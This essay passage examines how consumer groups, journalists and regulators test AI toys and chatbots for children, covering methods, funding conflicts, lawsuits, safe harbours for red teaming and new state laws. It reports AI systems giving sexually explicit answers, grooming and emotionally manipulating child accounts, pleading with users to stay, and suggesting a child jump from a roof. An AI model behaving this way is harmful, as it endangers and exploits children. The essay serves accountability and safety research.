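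None of these figures is weighted by sales. If the seven toys PIRG tested made up half of all AI toys in American homes, its tests would be relevant to half of the families that own one. But *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop* (Verghese, 2026) says that little-known outside vendors sold most of the toys the campaigners found, and PIRG has tested few of those.

The testers also tend to pick the same toys. From November 2025 to November 2026, PIRG, Common Sense Media and NBC News together ran more than 20 tests on only about 14 different toys. Some of this repetition is useful, since Kumma's improvement would have gone unnoticed if PIRG hadn't retested it. But only three of the seven toys in PIRG's 2026 report were new to its tests. At that rate, PIRG would need another 14 years to test the other 43 toys in a market of 50, even if no new ones appeared.

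The CPSC issued 498 violation notices for toys in the first half of 2025, or about 19 a week, while PIRG tested seven toys. These figures aren't directly comparable because the CPSC's counts only failures, while PIRG's counts every toy it tested. Measuring the CPSC's coverage would require knowing how many shipments its inspectors checked, including the ones that passed. Without that number, a low count of violations could mean either that toys are safe or that inspectors checked very few of them.

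Each notice also covers a whole shipment. Murray and colleagues estimate that the 498 shipments could have held between half a million and several million toys. Three million would be about 0.2% of the 1.5 billion toys and games that Americans buy in six months.

Small parcels are especially hard to check. By 2025, about 4 million a day were entering the US under an exemption for goods worth up to $800, and all the AI toys the campaigners found on Amazon cost less than that. The Trump administration ended the exemption in August 2025, which may give inspectors better information about the parcels' contents, but they still can't open every parcel.

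### Lead in fidget spinners and the age on the label

Testers have to decide whether a product counts as a children's product before they can test it as one. In 2017 PIRG found that a brass fidget spinner from Target contained 33,000 parts per million of lead, 330 times the limit for children's products, and that a second spinner, made of metal, contained 1,300 parts per million. Target and the distributor, Bulls i Toy, replied that the packaging was labeled for ages 14 and over. That made the spinners "general use products", which don't have to meet the limit for children's products.

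PIRG pointed out that Target's own website recommended the spinners for children 6 and up, and Target soon stopped selling them. The distributor's legal argument may have been right, but it was a poor answer to parents who had seen the spinners in a toy aisle, because the age on the package changed which limit applied without changing how much lead a seven-year-old would get on their hands.

Under US law, a vendor's age label is only one factor in deciding whether a product is a children's product. The CPSC also considers how the vendor advertises the product and whether people commonly see it as something for children, and it can disregard an unreasonable label. But someone has to notice each product and make the case against its label.

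Many AI toy listings have "for kids 3+" in the title but an age setting of 16 to 18. Some of this may be carelessness, since sellers who fill in a long form for hundreds of products will make mistakes. But a minimum age of 16 is also convenient for sellers because, on paper, it puts a toy above the age limits in the federal lead rules (12 and under), the children's privacy law (under 13) and California's coming ban on chatbot toys (under 16).

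The age setting could also hide the toy from testers. A researcher who filters a shop's listings by age would miss a plush rabbit listed for ages 16 to 18, and a shop that searches its own database for AI toys to remove might miss it too. The campaigners noticed the contradiction because they also read the titles.

Once testers have found a toy, its listed age matters much less to them than it would to the CPSC. PIRG can buy a toy rabbit listed as "for kids 3+", test it as a toy for three-year-olds and publish the result without first proving that it legally counts as one.

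### Chatbots, companion apps and cloned voices

A few products get most of the business in chatbots and companion apps, so testers can cover much of the market by testing those. In August 2025, TechCrunch published figures from the data company Appfigures, which counted 337 revenue-earning companion apps. The top 10% took 89% of the revenue. Testing those 34 or so apps would cover most of what customers spend, although some children will be using free apps that earn almost nothing.

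A single companion app can be very large, though. Users of Character.AI have created millions of characters. ParentsTogether Action, a US parents' group, and the Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online, tested 50 of them for *Darling Please Come Back Soon* (2025). Adult researchers talked to these characters for 50 hours, using accounts registered to children. They logged 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes, and classed 296 as grooming or sexual exploitation and 173 as emotional manipulation.

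Deleting the worst of the 50 characters would have done little for a child who was talking to one of the others. Character.AI went much further in October 2025, less than two months after the test, when it announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. It is hard to know how much the test contributed to this decision, because bereaved families were also suing the company and the FTC had just ordered it to hand over information about children's use. The change also works only if Character.AI can tell which users are under 18.

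For *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online harm, posed as 13-year-olds on ChatGPT and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They then sent each of 60 prompts on these subjects to OpenAI's model 20 times through the developer API. They judged 53% of the 1,200 replies harmful.

Repeating each prompt is a good way to account for the randomness of a model's answers, though it would be impractical for most toy testers, who have to speak each prompt aloud. But the 1,200 replies still cover only 60 prompts. The developer channel also lacks some of the ChatGPT app's protections, so the 53% may be too high for a teenager using the app.

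OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, which let parents link their account to a teenager's and set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable. Adam Raine's family had already sued by then, and the lawsuit probably mattered more than the test. The center tested again with 120 prompts for *The Illusion of AI Safety* (2025). GPT-5 gave harmful replies to 53% of them, and the older GPT-4o to 43%. (The match with the earlier 53% is a coincidence, since the prompts were different.) OpenAI objected that the test had bypassed the app's extra safeguards and didn't reflect improvements the company had made that month. Both sides may be right, because a new model can be worse by itself while the app around it gets safer. A toy maker that rents the model doesn't get the app's safeguards.

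Voice-cloning tools can harm people who have never used them, because a scammer needs only a short recording of someone's voice to make a convincing fake. In an assessment published in March 2025, Consumer Reports used tools from six companies to try to clone a voice from publicly available audio. Four of the companies, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, let users tick a box to confirm that the speaker had agreed, with no technical check. Descript and Resemble AI made it harder to clone a voice without the speaker's consent. There doesn't seem to be a public retest, so it is unclear whether the four have improved their checks.

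This test would be easy to repeat on toys. The campaigners found several Amazon listings advertising that a toy could copy a family member's voice, and a tester could try to give it a stranger's voice instead.

Which? tested for a more ordinary fault, wrong advice. It asked six AI tools 40 questions about money, law, health and consumer rights, had experts score the answers, and published the results in November 2025. Perplexity came top with 71%, ChatGPT got 64% and Meta AI came last with 55%. One question referred to a £25,000 yearly allowance for ISAs, Britain's tax-free savings accounts, when the real allowance was £20,000. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot didn't correct the mistake, so a saver who followed their advice could have broken the tax rules.

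Google and Microsoft responded mainly by reminding people to check the answers, which does little to fix the errors. But vendors have good commercial reasons to improve a chatbot that is wrong about ISAs, even without pressure from Which?, because the errors make it less useful. They have much less commercial reason to make a companion app easier for a lonely teenager to leave.

### What a short test can see

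Testers mostly look for harms that appear during a test. The table sorts four kinds of harm from easiest to hardest to detect in a short test.

| Harm | What a tester can observe in a few days | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit or dangerous answers | the answer itself | how often children get such answers |
| Data exposure | what the toy records, and any open door that the tester can find | whether someone else got in first |
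| Emotional dependence | pleas to stay, claims to be a friend | whether a child comes to depend on the toy |
| Slow developmental effects | almost nothing | whether the toy affects speech, friendships or play years later |

Testing a product's conversations can miss a serious data exposure. Common Sense Media's assessment of AI toys, dated 14 January 2026, included Bondu, a stuffed dinosaur for children aged 3 to 9. Four days earlier, two security researchers, Joseph Thacker and Joel Margolis, had found that anyone with a Gmail account could log in to the company's internal website. The site held more than 50,000 transcripts of children's conversations with the toy. It also listed children's names and birthdates, the names of family members, and each child's likes and dislikes, according to a letter to the company from US senator Maggie Hassan (Hassan (2026)).

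Bondu would have had this fault even if it had answered every question about knives perfectly. The researchers needed no special tools to find it, but they had to look at the company's website instead of talking to the dinosaur. Transcripts have a real safety benefit because parents can use them to check what a toy has said, but in this case strangers could do the same.

*Hacking An AI Children's Toy* (Thacker, 2026) reports that Margolis emailed the details to Bondu's chief executive at 6:44 on a Saturday evening, and that the company had taken its website offline ten minutes later. The lead engineer worked on fixes until 6 the next morning and found several related faults. The public heard about the leak on 29 January, almost three weeks after the company closed it.

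A private report worked well here because Bondu didn't dispute the fault and could close the website without asking anyone. Some of the toy's design was sensible. Bondu deleted voice recordings after a set period, and Thacker found no way to listen through the microphone or change what the toy said during a conversation.

But if someone had already copied a transcript, closing the website would not get it back. Hassan asked Bondu how many children were affected, whether it had warned its customers, and how it knew that nobody else had got in. An outside tester can't answer these questions, because the answers are in the company's records.

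Emotional dependence is harder to find than a leak. PIRG's researchers could tell a toy that they had to leave and record it asking them to stay. That response is evidence that the toy's design might make a child dependent, but a researcher's short test doesn't show whether it does.

Measuring dependence requires following users over time. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025), a study by a team from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, followed 981 adults who used ChatGPT for four weeks. It randomly assigned them to different kinds of conversation and to text or voice. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. However, participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use rather than resulted from it. Since a four-week study of nearly a thousand adults couldn't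 settle this question, PIRG is unlikely to settle it for three-year-olds by testing one teddy bear.

Developmental effects take longer still. Researchers at the University of Cambridge found only seven studies of AI toys and early development, all from 2019 to 2022, before toys with large language models became common.

A randomized trial would be expensive. Suppose that an AI toy slightly slows children's language development, by a fifth of a standard deviation. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, researchers need roughly 16 ÷ 0.2² = 400 children with the toy and 400 without it. At $100 each, the toys alone would cost $40,000, and researchers would have to follow 800 families for years. The vendor would probably replace the model several times before the results came out. Parents would also have to agree to let chance decide whether their child gets a toy that might be harmful.

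So a good result in a PIRG test should reassure parents much more about what a toy says about matches and knives than about the friendship it offers children. The result could even be misleading, because a vendor that filters out sexual topics and makes its toy more affectionate would do better in tests of explicit content, but children might find the toy harder to put down.

### Whether testing a few toys deters the rest

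Few toys get tested, and the evidence from 2026 suggests that fear of being tested next does little to make vendors fix the rest. Each of the three toys new to PIRG's tests that year (the GoLabs panda, the Ebloma yeti and the Ropet pet) had a fault much like one that PIRG had publicised in 2025. Their makers had a year to read about Kumma and test their own toys with the same questions.

NBC News also got much the same results in November 2026 as in its test a year earlier, which Tangermann takes as a sign that "nothing has really changed". That may be too strong, because NBC tested only a few toys each time, and reporters would have had no fault to report if a vendor had quietly repaired its toy. Some companies may also have decided not to make an AI toy after seeing what happened to FoloToy. But if fear of being tested had much effect across the market, faults would probably have been harder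 to find in toys near the top of Amazon's rankings.

The four toys that PIRG had tested before did not clearly do better than the three new ones. Alilo's rabbit, which had been tested before, gave sexually explicit answers, as did one of the new toys. With so few toys, we can learn almost nothing about whether naming a vendor works better than the threat of being named.

Testers could get better evidence by choosing some toys at random. If 20 toys drawn at random from a large market included six that talked about sex, the true share across the market would probably be between 12% and 54%. This range is wide, but repeating the draw each year would show any big improvement. PIRG's current way of choosing toys can't show whether the market has improved, however carefully it tests them.

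Choosing some products at random would also give obscure sellers some chance of being tested. If PIRG picked five well-known toys and drew two more from the other 45 on Amazon, each of those 45 would have about a 4% chance of being tested, far below the 40% that would make a fix worthwhile for the unbranded seller in the earlier example. Random tests would therefore be more useful for measuring how unsafe the toys on the market are than for pressuring sellers to improve them.

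Shops can stop selling untested toys even if testing doesn't deter manufacturers from making them. On 4 December 2026, eBay said it was removing AI toys for children from its sites worldwide (Verghese, 2026, *Breaking News*). This will remove some toys that would have passed PIRG's tests along with many that would have failed. Amazon had already acted, but its removal applies only to the US and Canada. Campaigners found nearly 30 AI toys on Amazon's UK site in late October, and British parents may still be able to buy most of them.

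## Who pays the testers, and what they risk

PIRG tests few toys partly because each test costs money. A tester that takes money from a company it rates may go easy on that company, while one that relies on donations needs findings that donors will notice. Regulators are funded by lawmakers, who have their own views about which companies to investigate.

### Readers, donors and vendors

Consumer Reports gets most of its income from its readers. In the year to May 2025 it took in $244.4 million, 85% from subscriptions, newsstand copies and other sales and 13% from contributions, according to its *Financials*. It had about 4.6 million members, 5% fewer than a year earlier. It accepts no advertising, but it can earn a commission when readers buy through shop links on its website.

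With that many paying readers, Consumer Reports can withstand a dispute with almost any manufacturer. But readers mostly pay for help with cars, mattresses and washing machines, so it has little financial reason to test a $99 talking teddy bear for weeks.

PIRG calls its state groups "citizen funded" in its *2023 Program Report* (2024), a booklet for members. The most recent breakdown available is from 2008, when U.S. PIRG got roughly as much from individuals as from foundations, according to Annenberg Classroom's *U.S. PIRG*. InfluenceWatch's *U.S. PIRG Education Fund*, a critical profile, points out that some campus groups have also collected fees from students automatically, which led to several court cases. There is no sign that toy makers pay for any of PIRG's work.

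Donors want to see results, though, and this seems to affect how PIRG describes its record. In 2015 it credited its toy reports with 150 "recalls and other actions". In the booklet for members, this became "more than 150 recalls", a much bigger claim because it counts the other actions as recalls.

Common Sense Media gets only about half of its funding from philanthropy, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Common Sense Media Is Fighting for Kids*. In May 2026 it launched the Youth AI Safety Institute, which tests AI products on a budget of $20 million a year (Hendrix 2026, *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*). The institute's funders include Anthropic, Pinterest and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Common Sense Media acknowledges that some funders make products it tests, but says that the institute alone is responsible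 for its standards and results. It names the funders but not the amounts they give, so outsiders can't tell how much the institute depends on any one of them.

Hendrix asked Bruce Reed, Common Sense Media's head of AI, about the conflict of interest. Reed answered that companies have no say in the tests or in what the institute publishes, and that "we get yelled at all the time" by the companies it rates. By then, the group had rated ChatGPT "high risk", Anthropic's Claude "moderate risk" and xAI's Grok "unacceptable". Anthropic, which got the best of these ratings, is a funder, and xAI is not on the list of funders. But ChatGPT, whose maker OpenAI is also a funder, did no better than a Google product for schools, and Google isn't on the list. Four ratings are too few to detect a bias, especially since the products differ.

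### Common Sense Media and OpenAI

Common Sense Media had been working with OpenAI for more than two years before the institute opened. In a partnership announced in January 2024, it agreed to write AI guidelines for families jointly with OpenAI and to use its own ratings to help pick family-friendly chatbots for OpenAI's store.

OpenAI and Common Sense Media then became opponents for a few months, as each planned to put its own measure on children and chatbots before California's voters. OpenAI's version largely repeated existing law, while Common Sense Media's would have banned children from using some AI systems, according to CalMatters (2026). On 9 January 2026 they merged the two into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) lists age checks and a ban on targeted advertising among the act's terms. Common Sense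 Media (2026) called it the most comprehensive youth AI safety effort in the country.

Other child safety groups were angry. Two California groups, CITED and Tech Oversight California, wrote to lawmakers that the measure defined "severe harms" so narrowly that it left out emotional distress caused by companion chatbots. CITED's John Bennett complained that Common Sense Media's chief executive, Jim Steyer, had negotiated with OpenAI alone, and that changing the measure later would take a two-thirds vote of the legislature. In March, the privacy group EPIC joined a coalition asking OpenAI to withdraw the measure, partly because it would limit families' ability to sue. At least seven families were already suing the company, according to EPIC (2026).

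In LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*, Common Sense Media replied that the measure would be the strongest law of its kind in the US, whether voters or the legislature passed it. That reply doesn't address the point about emotional distress. Steyer's strategic argument was better. He had said he would use any political tool to get most of what he wanted for children, and a compromise that passes may protect more of them than a stricter measure that OpenAI spends millions to defeat.

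OpenAI pledged $10 million to the campaign and provided all the funding for a coalition supporting the measure, according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily*, which cites reports in the Wall Street Journal and the San Francisco Standard. Some nonprofits had lent their names to the coalition without knowing that OpenAI funded it.

The partnership doesn't seem to have led to a lenient rating. In October 2026 Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI had launched in August, an "unacceptable risk" and asked the company to restrict ChatGPT to adults. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) mentions that OpenAI funds the group. A harsh rating is more convincing when the company being rated is a funder, although after months of criticism Common Sense Media also had a reason to show that it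 could be tough on OpenAI.

The bigger conflict is probably between testing and negotiating. A group that can call a product unacceptable has leverage over the vendor, and once it has written a law with that vendor, it has a reason to defend the law as good enough. Reed told Hendrix that the institute would leave advocacy to the rest of Common Sense Media, but the two share a name, and few parents will know which one is speaking.

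OpenAI also funds the development of measurement tools. In November 2026 it committed $2 million to a research network that will develop tools for measuring AI's risks and opportunities for children, according to OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*. Independent researchers could do excellent work with the money, but a vendor that helps pay for such tools should have no say in how they measure.

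### The end of Mozilla's guide

Funders can also move their money elsewhere. Mozilla's buyer's guide, *Privacy Not Included*, began in 2017 and put warning labels on connected toys, gadgets and apps that protected personal data poorly. Mozilla's *Privacy not included* explains that the staff read publicly available privacy policies, news reports and security information, and sent questions to the companies. They didn't buy the products or test them in a laboratory, which made it cheap to cover a lot of them. The guide had a team of two in 2021, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Meet Mozilla's Advocacy and Research Team*, and its 2023 edition covered more than 150 products.

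In November 2024 the Mozilla Foundation cut 30% of its staff and closed its separate advocacy division (Engadget, *Mozilla Foundation cuts 30 percent of its staff*, 2024). In October 2025 it launched *Nothing Personal*, a magazine with a monthly product review. The first review compared WhatsApp, iMessage and Signal (Mozilla Foundation, 2025). At three products a month, the magazine would need more than four years to cover as many products as the 2023 guide did.

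Mozilla closed its "Privacy Not Included" guide on 11 August 2026. In *Mozilla's "Privacy Not Included" has sunsetted*, users of a privacy forum wondered whether companies had complained or too few people had read the guide. There is no evidence that companies complained, and one user said the guide had been stagnant for a long time. Old pages are still available through the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, but Mozilla will no longer update its review of the Moxie robot, which had traced a child's words to the companies that received them.

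### Christmas, headlines and false alarms

In a pitch to journalists reprinted by Techrights (2023), Mozilla promoted its 2023 guide as one for holiday shoppers, with warning labels on the "creepiest products". PIRG also publishes its main toy report in November. This timing helps both parents, who are about to buy toys, and the testers, because editors want stories about presents and many donors give at the end of the year. It helps much less with a toy that goes on sale in January.

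The same pressure favours shocking examples. Television will cover a toy bear that explains bondage but not one that politely changed the subject 29 times out of 30. Common Sense Media's full assessment of AI toys has a section on what the toys get right. For example, they often reject explicit stereotypes with answers such as "That's not true", and they can encourage children to ask questions. The group's January 2026 press release left all of this out and listed four findings, all negative. The release contained nothing false, but most journalists read it before the full assessment.

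But a tester that exaggerates too much risks its reputation. Consumer Reports recovered from its mistaken car seat ratings of 2007, but a smaller group might not have. PIRG needs reporters to answer its calls every November, so it could lose coverage for years after a false alarm. A group that expects to publish only one report has much less to lose.

Common Sense Media took this risk when it tested ChatGPT for Teens. Its testers sent more than 4,000 prompts from accounts registered to 13- to 17-year-olds. They judged that ChatGPT failed to refer a teenager to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases where it should have. On more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, they could also discuss suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour without triggering an alert to the parent.

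*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's objection that many of the alert tests took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. If so, the testers found a gap in the first few hours rather than a permanent fault. That gap still matters to a parent who sets up the account and hands over the phone straight away, but it is a much smaller problem than alerts that never work. The two sides could settle this fairly easily by repeating the conversations on accounts that have been linked for a week.

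More tests wouldn't settle all of the dispute, because part of it is about what a parental control is for. Common Sense Media counted it as a failure that teenagers could leave Study Mode, which guides them through a problem instead of giving the answer, during hours their parents had set. OpenAI said it had designed the feature that way.

A false alarm can damage a tester such as PIRG, but missing a fault does it almost no harm, because nobody blames it for a dangerous toy it never bought. The CPSC, however, gets blamed for missing hazards and can also be sued for announcing them, so it has good reason to be slow.

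### When manufacturers sue

In 1970, Consumer Reports wrote that instruments heard through a Bose loudspeaker seemed "to wander about the room". Bose sued its publisher, Consumers Union. The trial judge found that the sound actually moved along the wall between the speakers, and awarded Bose about $115,000. In *Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984), the US Supreme Court upheld an appeals court's decision to overturn the award. Bose had to show that Consumers Union knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it, and a badly chosen phrase wasn't enough to prove that.

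This rule protects honest mistakes well, but the case took 13 years. Few groups that test AI toys could pay lawyers for that long.

In 1988 Consumer Reports rated the Suzuki Samurai, a small off-road car, "Not Acceptable" because it tipped up during a sharp swerve. Suzuki sued in 1996, accusing the magazine of rigging the test. It argued that the testers had changed the course after the car got through the original one, and that a senior editor had said that if nobody else could roll the car, he would. A federal appeals court decided that a jury could reasonably find that the test was rigged. The two sides settled in 2004, before any trial. Consumers Union, the magazine's publisher, paid no money and made no retraction.

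The Samurai case should worry anyone who tests chatbots, because their job is to keep trying until something goes wrong. A researcher who steers a chat from Peppa Pig to "kink" is changing the test conditions, much as the Samurai's testers changed the course. Testers can best protect themselves by recording every attempt, including those in which nothing went wrong, so that a jury can see how hard they pushed. Testers of AI toys have a big advantage over car testers because they can play a recording of what the toy said.

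Some US states let judges dismiss weak lawsuits over public speech early in the case. When the retailer Sharper Image sued Consumers Union over bad reviews of its air purifier, a judge in California dismissed the suit in 2004 under such a law, and Sharper Image had to pay $525,000 towards Consumers Union's legal costs.

In 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had published reports on hate speech on the network, and asked for millions of dollars in lost advertising. It argued that the center had broken X's terms of service by collecting posts automatically. Because X didn't sue for defamation, it didn't have to prove that the reports were false. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024 and wrote that it was about "punishing the Defendants for their speech". X appealed.

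The center's head, Imran Ahmed, is a British citizen who lives in the US. In December 2025 the State Department announced visa restrictions against him and four Europeans, accusing them of promoting censorship. A judge temporarily blocked the authorities from detaining him. The center's work includes testing ChatGPT, and consumer groups that only test toys haven't faced similar action.

### Terms of service and safe harbours

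Testing a chatbot, unlike taking apart a teddy bear, can break the product's terms of service. AI companies commonly forbid users to get around safety measures, which much safety testing involves. Testers also give false ages to see what a child would see, and PIRG signed up with model suppliers as an invented toy company. The US Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 stops companies from using standard contracts to ban honest reviews, but it doesn't stop them from closing a reviewer's account.

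Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, and his colleagues proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). ("Red teaming" means attacking a system to find its faults.) They asked AI companies to make two promises:

- a legal safe harbour, in which the company agrees not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find
- a technical safe harbour, in which it agrees not to suspend their accounts for that work, with outside bodies such as universities vetting researchers, or at least an independent appeal

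A company's promise not to suspend researchers' accounts matters more in practice than its promise not to sue them. Companies rarely sue researchers, but their software can automatically suspend an account in seconds, perhaps halfway through a test.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) adds proposals for a standard form for reporting faults, reporting programmes that cover more than security holes, and a system for passing one report to every company it affects. That system would suit toys well. If a fault lies in the language model, every toy maker that rents the model needs to know, and PIRG can't find out who they all are.

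Companies have adopted parts of the proposal. Several already promised not to sue people who look for security holes, though not necessarily people who look for harmful answers. OpenAI extended its promise to some research on model safety after seeing a draft of the 2024 paper, according to Longpre and colleagues. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs fault-reporting programmes for other companies, published standard safe harbour wording for AI research that its customers can adopt. No major supplier is known to have accepted the whole proposal, including protection against suspension for anyone who tests in good faith.

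No US law seems to require it either. In 2024 the US Copyright Office turned down a request to exempt AI safety research from the ban on breaking digital locks, partly because it thought researchers' main problems came from contracts and account suspensions, which copyright law couldn't fix.

### Invited evaluators

Some testers don't need a safe harbour because the company has given them access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These four organisations publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and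 ask for delays.

A tester who buys a toy in a shop gets the same product a family would, and the vendor doesn't know about the test. But the tester can't see the vendor's instructions to the AI model, customer complaints or recent software changes. An evaluator invited by an AI company may see equivalent material, but the company chooses the evaluator and agrees on what it can examine. The evaluator may also hesitate to embarrass the company if it wants to keep its access.

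Toy makers would benefit from both kinds of tester. If FoloToy had let an outsider read its server's instructions in November 2025, the outsider could have learned why the Kumma bear stopped talking about sex. PIRG would still have needed to buy a bear to confirm that it had stopped.

### When a vendor likes the result

Vendors welcome civil society testing when they do well. After Amazon removed Miko's robots, Miko cited PIRG's 2026 report and its own kidSAFE+ seal in its defense, Giella reported. PIRG had found real improvements in the Miko 3 and called its guardrails the "most consistent" of seven toys. But they may still not be very good, since the comparison group included two toys that had explicit conversations about sex. The kidSAFE+ seal covers only children's privacy.

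Miko also left out the test its toy did badly in. Common Sense Media tested the Miko 3 and two other toys before concluding that AI toys pose unacceptable risks for young children. A parent who saw only Miko's statement would think that the testers agreed about the Miko 3.

Testers can't easily stop companies from using good results in advertisements. Consumer Reports forbids the practice, but when it sued the maker of Regina vacuum cleaners for quoting a good review on television, a federal appeals court let the advertisement run in 1983. Britain's Which? and Germany's Stiftung Warentest charge manufacturers a fee to print a good result on the box. This gives them some control over the wording, but it also makes some of their income depend on giving good results.

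OpenAI has also used Common Sense Media's name. Its letter to California's governor about a state bill, SB 1119, describes the safety features of ChatGPT for Teens and links to the January press release about their joint measure. Common Sense Media's approval of a proposed law is not evidence that the product is safe, and the group later found it unsafe.

### The CPSC's budget and independence

The CPSC, which has to cover around 15,000 types of product, had a budget of about $151 million in 2025, roughly $93 million less than Consumer Reports took in that year. For 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress for $135 million, an 11% cut, and proposed moving the agency's work into the Department of Health and Human Services. Abolishing the separate commission would take an act of Congress.

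Congress designed the agency to be hard for a president to control. It has up to five commissioners with seven-year terms, no more than three from one party, and the law lets the president remove them only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed all three Democrats, Mary Boyle, Alexander Hoehn-Saric and Richard Trumka, without citing either reason. They had recently voted to propose safety rules for lithium-ion batteries, which can catch fire, and had opposed staff cuts. A federal judge reinstated them in June, but in July the Supreme Court, in *Trump v. Boyle*, let the dismissals take effect while the case continued. A Republican commissioner left in August, leaving Peter Feldman, the acting chairman, as the only commissioner.

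A single commissioner can decide quickly, and the agency announced a record number of recalls in 2025. But no other commissioner remained to write a dissent when it dropped a case, and the commissioner could expect to lose his job if he displeased the president. This gives a regulator a strong reason to choose targets the White House already dislikes. Under Feldman the agency has concentrated on Chinese products. Many of them are dangerous, as the warnings about button batteries show, so the policy may well have saved lives. But it also suits an administration in a trade dispute with China, and dangerous products from American companies put children at just as much risk.

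Democrats on the commission felt political pressure as well. In January 2023 Trumka suggested that the CPSC might ban gas stoves because of the indoor pollution they cause. After an uproar from the gas industry and politicians of both parties, Hoehn-Saric, then the chairman, said within days that he wasn't looking to ban them.

Manufacturers have quieter ways to influence the agency. They help write the voluntary standards that it often has to rely on, can challenge its rules in court, and get a chance to object before it names their products. PIRG doesn't have to give Alilo any of these opportunities. A president also can't order PIRG to leave a company alone, though a foundation could stop paying for the tests.

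## What the law provides for toys and still lacks for AI

PIRG doesn't answer to the president, but its lead tests get much of their force from the government. When it reports lead in a fidget spinner, Congress has already set the limit, a CPSC-accredited laboratory can measure the lead, doctors have known for decades what lead does to children, and a company that breaks the limit risks a fine. PIRG has little of this support when it reports a conversation with an AI teddy bear, and relies mainly on its recording of the bear.

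### The 2008 Act

The lead-painted toys that Mattel and RC2 recalled in 2007 were already illegal, because federal rules had capped lead in paint at 600 parts per million since 1978. But most toys reached shops without any independent check. Mattel learned from a European retailer about the paint that led to its first big lead recall that summer.

The Chicago Tribune investigated why the CPSC had missed so many dangerous products. One story was about Kenny Sweet, a toddler who died in 2005 after swallowing tiny magnets from a building set. A preschool owner had warned the agency about the same toy months earlier. The series also covered car seats and cribs. It won a Pulitzer Prize, and the prize board credited it with recalls and action in Congress. Advocates had wanted parts of the new law for years. The section that makes crib manufacturers offer registration cards is named after Danny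 Keysar, whose death led to the founding of Kids In Danger.

Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act in July 2008, by 424 votes to 1 in the House and 89 to 3 in the Senate. After a year in which the recalls had cost toy companies so many sales, it would probably have passed something even without the Tribune or PIRG. Reporters and advocates probably had more influence on what the law contained. Among other things, the Act

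- lowered the limit for lead in paint to 90 parts per million, and set a limit for the rest of a children's product that fell to 100 by 2011
- required an outside laboratory to test children's products before sale
- turned the toy industry's voluntary safety standard, ASTM F963, into a legal requirement
- raised the maximum fine for a related series of violations from about $1.8 million to $15 million
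- ordered the CPSC to set up a public database of complaints, now at SaferProducts.gov

The testing rule probably mattered most, since the 2007 toys had broken a limit that already existed. The CPSC put off enforcing the tests for lead content until the end of 2011, partly because small toy makers couldn't afford them. It also let some of Mattel's own laboratories do the testing, instead of outside ones, provided that Mattel shielded them from pressure by the rest of the company.

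In 2015, U.S. PIRG Education Fund said the stronger rules had helped get some of the most dangerous toys off the market, but it still found toys that violated the rules.

### No agreed standard for what a toy may say

A standard for conversation would need at least three parts: a list of things a toy must not say to a child of a given age, a method for testing whether it says them, and the highest failure rate a toy can have and still pass. No US law seems to contain all three.

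New York has started to list prohibited chatbot features in a law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026. The law names twelve kinds that companies may not offer to minors, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Five Years* (2026). Among them are features that make a child emotionally dependent on the chatbot, draw the child into explicit talk about sex or promote self-harm (Hughes, *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*, 2026). Washington State's legislature passed a bill that sets similar limits and requires hourly reminders that the user is talking to an AI, according to The Toy Association, the US industry's trade body.

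These laws don't specify an acceptable failure rate. If a toy produces explicit content in one session out of 10,000, a prosecutor could argue that it violates a ban on such content, and the vendor could reply that no language model can be guaranteed never to produce it. Under either interpretation, a laboratory would need to know how many sessions to run and what to ask before it could certify the toy.

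The toy industry may write the first real standard for AI toys. The Toy Association is developing safety guidelines for them, according to The Dispute Index's *AI chatbot toy ban* (2026). ASTM F963 also began as a voluntary standard, and Congress could make it compulsory in 2008 because it already existed. A voluntary standard for AI toys could still lead to a binding one, even though critics will suspect toy makers of going easy on themselves. The guidelines would be most useful if they included a test that PIRG could run on a toy from a shop.

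### Whether the CPSC can act on words

The CPSC's founding law defines "risk of injury" as "a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness". A toy bear is plainly a consumer product, but it is much less clear whether something it says can be a defect, or whether a child's distress is an injury or an illness.

The easiest case for the CPSC would be a toy's remark that leads to a physical accident. In *Sen. Gounardes' Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* (New York State Senate, 2026), a press release for his bill to ban AI toys, Senator Andrew Gounardes quotes a tester who told a Miko robot about jumping from a bunk bed and asked where else to jump from. The robot answered, "You could try a tree, a bench, your roof, or a window", and added a reminder to be safe. The CPSC regularly deals with falls, and it wouldn't need a theory of psychological harm to be concerned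 about this answer.

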